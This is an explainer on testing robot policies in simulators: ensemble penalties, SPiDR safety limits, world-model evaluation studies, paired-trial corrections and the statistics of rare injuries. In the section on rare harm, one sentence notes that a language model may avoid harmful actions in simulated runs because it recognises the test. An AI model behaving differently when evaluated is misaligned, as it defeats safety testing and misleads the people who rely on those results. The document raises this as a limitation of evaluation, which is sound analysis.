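An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually with different random starting parameters or different samples of the data. Where recordings are plentiful, the models tend to make the same prediction. Where recordings are scarce, each fills the gap in its own way, so disagreement is a rough sign that the prediction is a guess. The developer can subtract a penalty from the predicted reward:

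$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ measures the disagreement and $\lambda$ sets its weight. MOPO and MOReL, two methods that Dann and colleagues cite, train an agent on a fixed set of recordings and penalise it for leaving that data.

Suppose the models predict 10 points for action A but disagree by 4, and predict 7 points for action B but disagree by 0.5. With a weight of 1 on disagreement, A is worth $10 - 4 = 6$ and B is worth $7 - 0.5 = 6.5$, so the agent chooses B. With a weight below about 0.86, the agent would choose A, and the recordings may not be enough to determine the right weight.

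The penalty fails when all the models make the same mistake. Suppose A is really worth 2 points, but no recording shows a grip like it failing, so every model predicts about 10 and the disagreement is only 0.2. The agent then values A at 9.8 and still prefers it to B. Raising the penalty's weight widens A's lead, because B now has the larger disagreement and loses more.

One can see why by splitting the prediction of model $i$ into the true value $y$, an error $b$ that all the models share and an error $e_i$ of its own:

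$$\hat y_i = y + b + e_i$$

The differences between models depend only on the $e_i$, because $y$ and the shared error $b$ cancel. Adding more models gives a better estimate of the typical $e_i$ but doesn't help estimate $b$. Shared errors are common because the models usually share data, design and inputs. For instance, if no camera shows the back of a berry, no model in the ensemble can detect a bruise there.

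The penalty can also leave the optimiser exploiting the errors that are hardest to notice. It lowers the reward where the models' predictions differ widely, so the false rewards still worth pursuing are those on which the predictions agree. A more varied ensemble, such as one that includes a hand-written simulator alongside the networks, should have fewer shared errors. But if every member leaves out the same effect, their predictions will still agree and be wrong.

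### Training against a policy that looks for errors

An ensemble penalty keeps the policy away from situations where the simulator may be wrong. Dann and colleagues do the opposite and send a policy into those situations to collect data for correcting the simulator. They express this as a game between two players:

$$\min_{\hat T}\; \max_{\pi}\; \big| J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \big|$$

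One player looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, whether too high or too low. The other adjusts the simulator $\hat T$ to minimize this error. If the largest error is small enough, the simulator meets the policy-value criterion for every policy in the game.

The first player can treat its search as a reinforcement learning problem, as mentioned earlier. It keeps the real dynamics and replaces the task's reward with the simulator's one-step error:

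$$r_{\text{err}}(s,a) = W_1\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a),\, \hat T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If the simulator always places a berry 2 millimetres too far to the left, for example, the distance is 2 millimetres. For any policy, Dann and colleagues prove that

$$\big|J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\big| \le \gamma L\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{\text{err}}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

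where $L$ is the most by which the simulated value can change per unit of distance between two states. A prediction that is off by some distance can change the value of what follows by at most $L$ times that distance, and the formula adds up these effects over the episode, with later ones discounted.

The paper describes this relation as a duality, but the inequality holds in only one direction. If no policy can collect much error, the simulator's estimate of every policy's value is nearly right. The estimate may also be right for a policy that collects a lot of error, because the errors may cancel or may not affect the reward. For example, if the simulator leaves out the static on a television, an agent could earn a high error reward by pointing its camera at the screen.

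Dann and colleagues note a similar problem, in which the error-seeking policy concentrates on the chaotic movements of a robot that has already fallen over. In practice they therefore add some of the ordinary task reward, which keeps the policy roughly competent while it looks for errors. The training then repeats a cycle:

1. The current error-seeking policy collects transitions from the target system.
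2. A critic network, which resembles the discriminator used to train the walking simulator, learns to estimate how far the simulator's predictions are from these transitions.
3. The simulator trains on the new data.
4. The policy trains to find the errors that remain.

In the five control tasks discussed under fidelity, this approach reduced error in the regions with abrupt dynamics by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with conventional training. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, this error fell from 0.140 to 0.075. Average error also fell in every task except the pendulum.

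However, the comparison gives the new method an advantage. It kept adding transitions where its simulator's error was high, while the conventional simulator had only the initial data, which included few transitions from the difficult regions. Some of the gain must come from having more data about those regions. Adding the same number of randomly chosen transitions to the conventional simulator's data would show how much the choice of transitions contributed.

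A second experiment is fairer in this respect. Both methods could take a million steps in the target system, but the conventional one collected its data with an agent that pursued the ordinary task reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each finished simulator. Those from the error-seeking method's simulator came close to the best achievable reward in all four tasks, while those from the conventional simulator did poorly in three. The error-seeking method trained its final simulator with an ordinary loss on the data its policy had collected, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from the choice of data.

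These tests are small, with tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and moving a two-jointed arm to a target. The most complex robot in the accuracy tests had a state of 23 numbers, and the "real" system was always another simulation. A million steps would take the strawberry arm about 14 hours, which is feasible, but the method would spend that time steering the arm into situations that its simulator predicts badly, including some where it hits a joint limit or presses against a wire. These experiments do no damage in simulation, but they could destroy a real arm. The method also requires control over what data to collect, so a developer who has only old recordings can't use it in this form.

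### Meeting a safety limit on the first real run

SPiDR (Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization) is for developers who cannot let an untested policy explore the real system. It trains the policy only in simulation and is designed to meet a safety limit from the first real run. Besides the reward, each step has a cost $c(s,a)$, for example 1 whenever a joint is too close to the end of its range. The policy must keep its expected total cost $C(\pi)$, with later costs discounted, within a budget $d$.

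The method starts from a version of the simulation lemma:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\le\; C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D(s,a)\big]$$

$C_{\text{sim}}$ is the average cost over the randomised simulators. $D(s,a)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. $L_C$ is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states.

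Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the future cost changes by at most 10 per metre, and the simulator misplaces the robot by an average of 1 millimetre per step. The last term is then $990 \times 0.001 = 0.99$. To guarantee a real cost of at most 1, the policy's simulated cost would have to be almost zero.

Nobody can compute $D$ without data from the real system. As and colleagues assume that it is finite and estimate it from disagreement. At every step, several copies of the simulator with different physical settings predict the next state from the same state and action. The variance of these predictions, summed over all the numbers that make up the state, is $v(s,a)$. SPiDR adds this to the cost:

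$$\tilde c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

The rest of training is ordinary domain randomisation, except that the total of $\tilde c$ must stay within the budget. In a simulated task where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, $v$ was highest near the upright position, where a small difference determines which way the pole falls. In three other simulated tasks, eight copies were enough to keep the policy within its limit, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

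The safety theorem assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the true gap everywhere, so the real cost can't exceed the penalised cost in simulation. Training keeps the penalised cost within the budget, which means the real cost is within the budget too. The theorem also assumes that some policy can keep the penalised cost within the budget. If none can, the developer needs a better simulator or data from the real system.

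The researchers tested policies on a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot (ten trials per policy). The car had to reach a goal on a course with obstacles. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn without moving any joint into the outer part of its range. SPiDR stayed within the limit on both robots. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real robots. The Go1 result was the same when the researchers used a different training algorithm.

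Caution did not noticeably hurt performance. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomisation lost a similar amount of reward when moved to the real robot. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward because the faster, less cautious policies often overshot the goal. Caution usually reduces performance, so this result may be specific to tasks where going too fast is a mistake.

Another robust method, RAMU, followed the commands in only 12% of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. The comparison is weak evidence about the two kinds of penalty, because RAMU used only one simulator setting in training. As and colleagues acknowledge that RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomisation.

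They also tried a simpler precaution on the car, lowering the cost budget during training. Even with a budget of zero in simulation, the real cost exceeded the limit, partly because the training algorithm failed to find a policy with no cost. Lowering the budget adds the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR adds more where the simulators' predictions differ.

### What the guarantee is worth when nobody knows the bound

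Under the theorem, the policy is safe if the penalty is large enough, but how large depends on $L_C$ and $D$, which a developer with only a simulator doesn't know. In practice, As and colleagues suggest choosing weights $\lambda$ that make the penalty about as large as the cost. They suggest trying the highest weight first on the real robot, then lowering it until the real cost is close to the budget. On the race car, they compared weights from 45 to 65 and found that 45 was enough.

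SPiDR therefore needs no real data for training, but this procedure uses real runs to adjust the weight. The first run relies on the developer's judgement that the starting weight is high enough. A developer who started too low could not tell from the simulator, because the policy would satisfy the penalised limit there whether or not the weight was high enough.

A second theorem in the paper tries to justify using disagreement as a stand-in for the real gap. With high probability,

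$$D(s,a) \;\le\; C_1\, v(s,a) + C_2\,\varepsilon + \text{terms that shrink as the number of copies grows}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real dynamics may lie from the average of the randomised simulators. The proof measures this distance by KL divergence, which is infinite if the real system can do something that none of the simulators ever does. An arm that breaks once in 10,000 real episodes and never in simulation violates the assumption, so the theorem gives no protection against that failure.

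The theorem also requires that the copies' predictions always differ by some minimum amount. Otherwise they could all make the same wrong prediction, as in any ensemble, and $v$ would be zero. The paper calls this condition mild because many real systems are noisy. But the only noise that enters $v$ is what the developer put into the simulator. Adding noise to every prediction raises the penalty by a similar amount everywhere, so it doesn't show where the simulator is missing an effect.

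Irreversible damage can also make the bound less practical by making $L_C$ very large. If a robot is safe 1 millimetre from the edge of a table but falls when it goes over, its expected future cost changes sharply over a tiny distance. The penalty needed for a guarantee may then prevent the robot from working near the edge at all. Because the budget limits only the average cost, even a valid guarantee allows an occasional very bad run if the others are good enough.

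The guarantee is more useful if the developer has independent evidence for the bound. Suppose bench tests show that an arm with a load of up to 1 kilogram never ends a control step more than 1 millimetre from its simulated position. An engineer who can also justify a value for $L_C$ can calculate a sufficient penalty, which supports a safety argument for loads of up to 1 kilogram. Without such evidence, the theorem only gives conditions under which the policy would be safe. The evidence that they hold comes from the trials with two robots and on six simulated tasks, in which the penalty was larger than the actual increase in cost. For a simulated humanoid, the margin was close to zero.

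The developer can test the bound further by comparing each step recorded in cautious real runs with the simulator's prediction and checking whether the penalty would have covered the error. If the penalty would have been too small for even one step, the weight is too low or the simulators are missing something. If every step passes, the bound holds for the situations the robot has met, but it is still an assumption for situations the cautious policy avoided.

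## What a safety test in a simulator can show

Comparing recorded steps with a simulator's predictions tests one assumption behind a safe policy. Before release, a developer also needs to know the simulator's predictive validity, which is how well a policy's results in whole simulated trials predict its results in real ones. Predictive validity applies only to particular policies, tasks and outcomes. For example, a simulator may be very good for predicting how often the strawberry arm picks a berry but useless for predicting how often it injures someone.

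### Ranking, success rates and rare failures

A developer might trust a simulated test only to rank policies from best to worst. A stronger claim is that the test gives each policy's success rate. The hardest claim to support is that it predicts rare failures, which often matter most for safety. Suppose three policies for the arm have these results:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated injuries per 10,000 attempts | Real injuries per 10,000 attempts |
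|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 90% | 0 | 5 |
| B | 60% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| C | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

Every simulated success rate is 20 percentage points too low, but the simulator still ranks the policies by success in the correct order. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success is 1, because a constant offset doesn't affect it. Policy A has the highest success rate in both settings, but it is the only one that injures people. Correcting the success rates would not reveal the injuries, since five in 10,000 attempts change a success rate by at most 0.05 points.

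A high correlation between simulated and reference success rates doesn't guarantee that a simulator will identify the best of several good policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two video world models on eight policies, with a conventional simulator as the reference. One model's success rates correlated with the reference at 0.91. But for the three strongest policies, which succeeded in 79%, 82% and 85% of reference trials, it predicted 67%, 69.3% and 66.7%, ranking the best policy last of the three. The correlation was still high because the eight policies' reference success rates ranged from 29.3% to 85%, and the model's predictions separated the poor policies from the good ones. The other model, PrimeSim itself, ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

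### Google DeepMind's Veo study

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), the Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind tested a video world model against more than 1,600 real robot trials, an unusually large number. The trials covered eight policy checkpoints (versions of a policy saved during development). The world model was Veo 2, Google's video generator, which the team had further trained on robot recordings so that it could predict four camera views from the robot's planned movements.

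For the main comparison, a two-armed robot attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The team varied the objects' positions, the background and the wording of the instructions, which sometimes contained typos or were in another language. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated attempt started from the first real camera images and lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

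The simulator ranked the eight checkpoints accurately, and its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower. The team says contact with small objects is still hard to simulate, and shows a video in which an object appears from nowhere during a grasp.

Success rates that are lower in the simulator than in reality can hide harm, even though they might look like a safety margin. If a simulated arm keeps failing to pick up a knife, the test never shows what the arm would do while holding it.

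The team then tested conditions outside the training range. They used an image editor to change the first picture by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. To check the predictions, they recreated the edited scenes with real objects. They measured errors in ranking by the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{j}\;\big|R_i - R_j\big|\cdot v_{ij}$$

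Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy or condition $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator puts $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 0, and misordering two policies with nearly equal real success rates raises the score only slightly.

For the checkpoint that did best in the ordinary scenes, the MMRV across the changed conditions was 0.06. A ranking of four conditions would get the same score if it swapped two whose real success rates were 12 points apart. The correlation was 0.86, and the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would reduce performance the least and unfamiliar objects the most. The success rates it predicted were again too low. With unfamiliar objects, all five checkpoints in this part of the study did poorly in reality, which made them harder to rank.

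To look for unsafe behaviour, the team generated scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. They left out obviously dangerous commands, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a separate filter can reject those without a simulation. In one simulated scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand on the way to the block. In another, it closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. When the team restaged these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

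These checks show that the simulator can find real faults. The team presents them as examples and gives no rates, so the checks do not show how often a predicted violation fails to occur in reality, or how often the simulator misses a real one. Finding missed violations would require recreating, with a real robot, scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

### Agreement on success without agreement on failure

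Other simulators err in different directions. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports that video models tended to underestimate real success before further training on the robot's own data. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a model with a correlation of 0.95 with real outcomes and the fitted line

$$\text{predicted} = 0.82 \times \text{real} + 10.53$$

in percentage points. A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 19% of the time, while one at 90% would appear to be at 84%. This model makes weak policies look better than they are, so a developer can't assume that simulated scores are always too low.

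A predicted success rate also depends on whoever judges the generated videos. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a simulated evaluation includes the errors of both the world model and the judge, and calls for checking the results against paired real outcomes.

Pooling results across tasks can make a simulator look better at comparing policies than it is. ProWorld's correlation covers 12 combinations of policy and task. If some tasks are much harder than others, a model can get a high correlation by predicting only which tasks are hard. Comparing policies within one task is a stricter test. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports a higher correlation, 0.983, across six policies in 90 matched real sessions. But its model received each policy's actions in advance, so the policies never had to react to images the model generated.

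*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared five policies within each of 20 tasks and let them react to the generated images. Its main reference was RoboTwin, a conventional simulator. Running the same policies in RoboTwin a second time gave an average correlation of 0.942 with the first run. The best of seven world models, DW05, reached 0.597, and four of the seven were below 0.05.

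They also recorded the stage at which each attempt failed, such as grasping or placing. On this measure, the correlation across policies fell to 0.052 for DW05, while the correlation between repeated runs of RoboTwin was still 0.903. In RoboTwin, one policy that had to arrange blocks by size failed to grasp the small block in 66% of attempts and failed to place it in 16%. In DreamDojo's videos, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on the videos would try to improve placing when the main problem was grasping.

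A small change in a scene can make a reliable policy unreliable, and world models often failed to predict the drop in success. One policy for picking up a bottle succeeded in every RoboTwin trial with the bottle turned by 60 degrees and in none with it turned by 80. Four of the seven models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the change in success. That figure partly reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They looked for drops of at least 30 points, so the test cannot show how often a model predicts a drop that doesn't occur.

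Few reusable benchmarks test what happens when someone acts on a prediction. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks from 2017 to 2026. Of these, 113 run a policy in an environment and score its success. Another 43 score predictions or generated videos without executing anything. Only four turn a prediction into actions, execute them and score the result.

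Even among those four, Zhang and colleagues list two, WorldArena and WorldSimBench, as using only simulated environments. The survey covers benchmarks, not developers' validation of their own models, so it shows that outsiders have few standard ways to repeat such validation, but not that it is rare.

### Correcting a simulated result with paired trials

If a simulator's success rates are wrong, a developer can use a small number of real trials to measure the error and then subtract it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) introduces one such method, SureSim, which requires paired trials in which the same policy attempts the same scene once in reality and once in the simulator.

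Let $y_i$ be the real result in paired scene $i$, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $f_i$ be the simulated result. In a simple version of the method, the developer also runs $N$ further scenes only in the simulator, and estimates the real success rate as

$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{simulated rate}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

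Suppose the arm succeeds in 85% of 2,000 simulated runs. We then run 50 scenes both in simulation and in reality. The arm succeeds only in simulation in 7 of them, and only in reality in 1. The correction is $(1-7)/50 = -0.12$, so the estimated real-world success rate is $85 - 12 = 73\%$.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 50 pairs. The difference $y_i - f_i$ is $-1$ in seven scenes, $+1$ in one and 0 in the rest, which gives it a variance of $8/50 - 0.12^2 = 0.146$. The approximate 95% margin is

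$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.146}{50} + \frac{0.85\times 0.15}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.107$$

or about 11 points either way. Fifty real trials without a simulator would give a margin of about 12 points. That looks like a small gain, but reaching 11 points with real trials alone would take about 66 of them, so the simulator saves roughly a quarter of the hardware work. Running a million simulations instead of 2,000 would reduce the margin only from 10.7 to 10.6 points. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same kind of correction, likewise notes that more simulation narrows the interval only to a floor set by the variation in the paired differences.

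The gain is larger when simulation and reality agree scene by scene. If the only disagreements were two scenes that succeeded in simulation alone, the estimate would be 81% with a margin of about 6 points, compared with 11 from real trials alone, although the formula understates the margin when there are so few disagreements. If 12 scenes succeeded only in simulation and 6 only in reality, the estimate would again be 73%, but the margin would be 16 points, wider than with real trials alone. The correction helps only if the paired differences vary less than the real results do. If a simulator overstated every score by exactly the same amount, one pair would be enough to correct it.

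Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items and other objects, using 60 paired trials at a time. Their calculation was stricter than the one above and holds for small samples. For one policy, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method saved more than 25% of the hardware trials. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved more than 20%. But when they dropped the most difficult starting position for the second policy, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit. The arm did well from all the other positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences in performance between them.

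The guarantee applies only to scenes like those the developer sampled. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects and drew their additional simulated ones from a separate online collection, so they had to assume the two sets were similar enough. A correction measured for one policy also may not hold for another. If the developer trains the arm further in the same simulator and its simulated score rises to 95%, subtracting the old 12 points could leave an estimate that is far too high, because the extra points may come from exploiting the simulator.

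Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, use simulators in a way that needs no matching scenes. For each possible success rate $\mu$, a program keeps an imaginary gambler who bets against it. A real trial with outcome $y$ multiplies the gambler's wealth by

$$1 + \lambda\,(y - \mu)$$

where $\lambda$ is the stake. If $\mu$ is the true rate, the wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. The program therefore rules out any $\mu$ for which this happens, and the rates that remain form the interval.

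The simulators only help to choose the stakes. Suppose the simulated results suggest that a candidate rate of 90% is too high, and the program sets $\lambda$ to $-1$. Each failure then multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and each success by 0.9. If the robot's true success rate is 60%, the program will rule out 90% after roughly 16 trials. A poor simulator leads to bad bets and a wide interval, but the interval still has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate. The tester can also stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, whereas stopping early in this way would invalidate many ordinary intervals. Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower on average than those of the methods they compared, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials.

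The program can use many simulators at once because it can adjust how much it relies on each one as results come in. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) raises the possibility that deliberately varied simulators might be better for evaluation than one closely matched simulator, much as domain randomisation helps in training.

### Why rare harm is hardest

Suppose a policy causes an injury with probability $p$ in each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no injury in $n$ real trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

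$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If no trial causes an injury, the injury rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials, with 95% confidence. A hundred harmless trials show only that the rate is below about 3%. To claim fewer than one injury in 10,000 attempts, the developer needs about 30,000 real trials without an injury.

A million simulated runs without an injury show that the simulated rate is below about three in a million. If the simulator cannot produce a certain injury, the runs give no evidence of how often it happens in reality. For example, a simulator without people will never show a robot arm striking someone's hand. A language model may also avoid a harmful action in every simulated run because it recognises the test.

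Paired correction does not solve this problem. Suppose nobody gets hurt in any of 50 paired scenes, either in reality or in the simulator. Every difference is zero, so the formula gives a correction of zero with no uncertainty. But 50 harmless real trials are consistent with an injury rate of almost 6%. The formula understates the uncertainty because it estimates variation from the pairs, which usually don't include a rare failure. A method that is valid for small samples would avoid this mistake, but its interval would be wide.

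### Driving tests

If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the developer of a driverless car would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that the car does at least as well. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would take six years to drive that far. If the developer made a major change to the software in that time, the earlier miles might no longer count. The miles must also represent the conditions in which the cars will operate, since 300 million miles in a sunny city are little evidence of how safely a car drives on ice.

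Simulation can reduce the number of runs by concentrating on dangerous situations. Badithela and colleagues, one of whom works for the driverless-car company Waymo, describe earlier work that used importance sampling to estimate the safety of a driving policy. The tester simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur, then reduces their weight in the final estimate:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

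Here $P(x_i)$ is how often situation $x_i$ occurs in reality, $Q(x_i)$ is how often the tester simulates it, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car once per 100,000 miles. Ordinary simulated driving would need a billion miles to include 10,000 falls, but a tester can simulate 10,000 falls directly. If the car hits the cyclist in 2% of them, the estimated rate is one collision of this kind per 5 million miles.

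The result depends on two numbers that the tester cannot check in the simulation. Collisions are five times as frequent as estimated if cyclists really fall once per 20,000 miles, or if the simulated road has too much grip and the car would really hit 10% of the cyclists. Badithela and colleagues point out that the real distribution of situations is hard to model, which can bias the resulting guarantee. No weight can correct for a situation the tester never simulates, such as an encounter with a kind of vehicle nobody thought to include.

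Driving researchers have also combined simulated tests with records of real drives, using the correlation between the two to reduce uncertainty. This method, called control variates, resembles paired correction. In simulated tests by Badithela and colleagues, its intervals could become less reliable with more simulated runs, because the method did not properly account for having few real results.

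Learned simulators are now also starting to be used in this field. The Veo study describes GAIA-3, from the driving company Wayve, as a similar demonstration of how world models and scene editing can support safety evaluation.

World Labs, which bought a robot simulation company in July 2026, says in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that its simulations predict both the relative performance of policies on hardware and the regions where they fail. Neither claim covers how often a rare injury occurs. The company also cites driverless cars trained partly on simulated data as a reason to expect similar progress in robotics, but notes that a car has a simpler body and task than a general-purpose robot. Success with simulated driving is therefore limited evidence for an arm that handles soft fruit next to people.

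### What simulated tests do well

A simulator lets a developer test situations that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a person putting a hand in front of an untested robot arm. The developer can vary the position of the hand hundreds of times in simulation, then use a dummy hand to check the worst cases on the real robot.

Simulated tests are also easy to repeat. A developer can test two versions of a policy with exactly the same berries, lighting and random disturbances, so a difference in their results isn't due to one version getting easier scenes. After every change to the policy, the developer can rerun each scene in which an earlier version did something dangerous. Badithela and colleagues note that on real hardware, even repeated trials from the same starting position can turn out differently.

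A simulator does not need accurate failure rates to help testers find faults. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 possible scenes would lead the real arm to hurt someone. A simulator flags 40 scenes as dangerous, but only 10 of them are, so three quarters of its warnings are false and it misses half of the dangerous scenes. Testers who restage the 40 flagged scenes with dummies will still find 10 real faults. If they restaged 40 random scenes instead, they would probably find none, because the expected number is 0.08.

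A real trial can confirm each of those faults, but the other 9,960 scenes still contain 10 that the simulator missed. To learn about these, testers also have to restage some of the scenes the simulator passed. If they choose 300 at random and nothing goes wrong, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the passed scenes are dangerous. In this example the true share is 0.1%, so they would probably find none of the 10.
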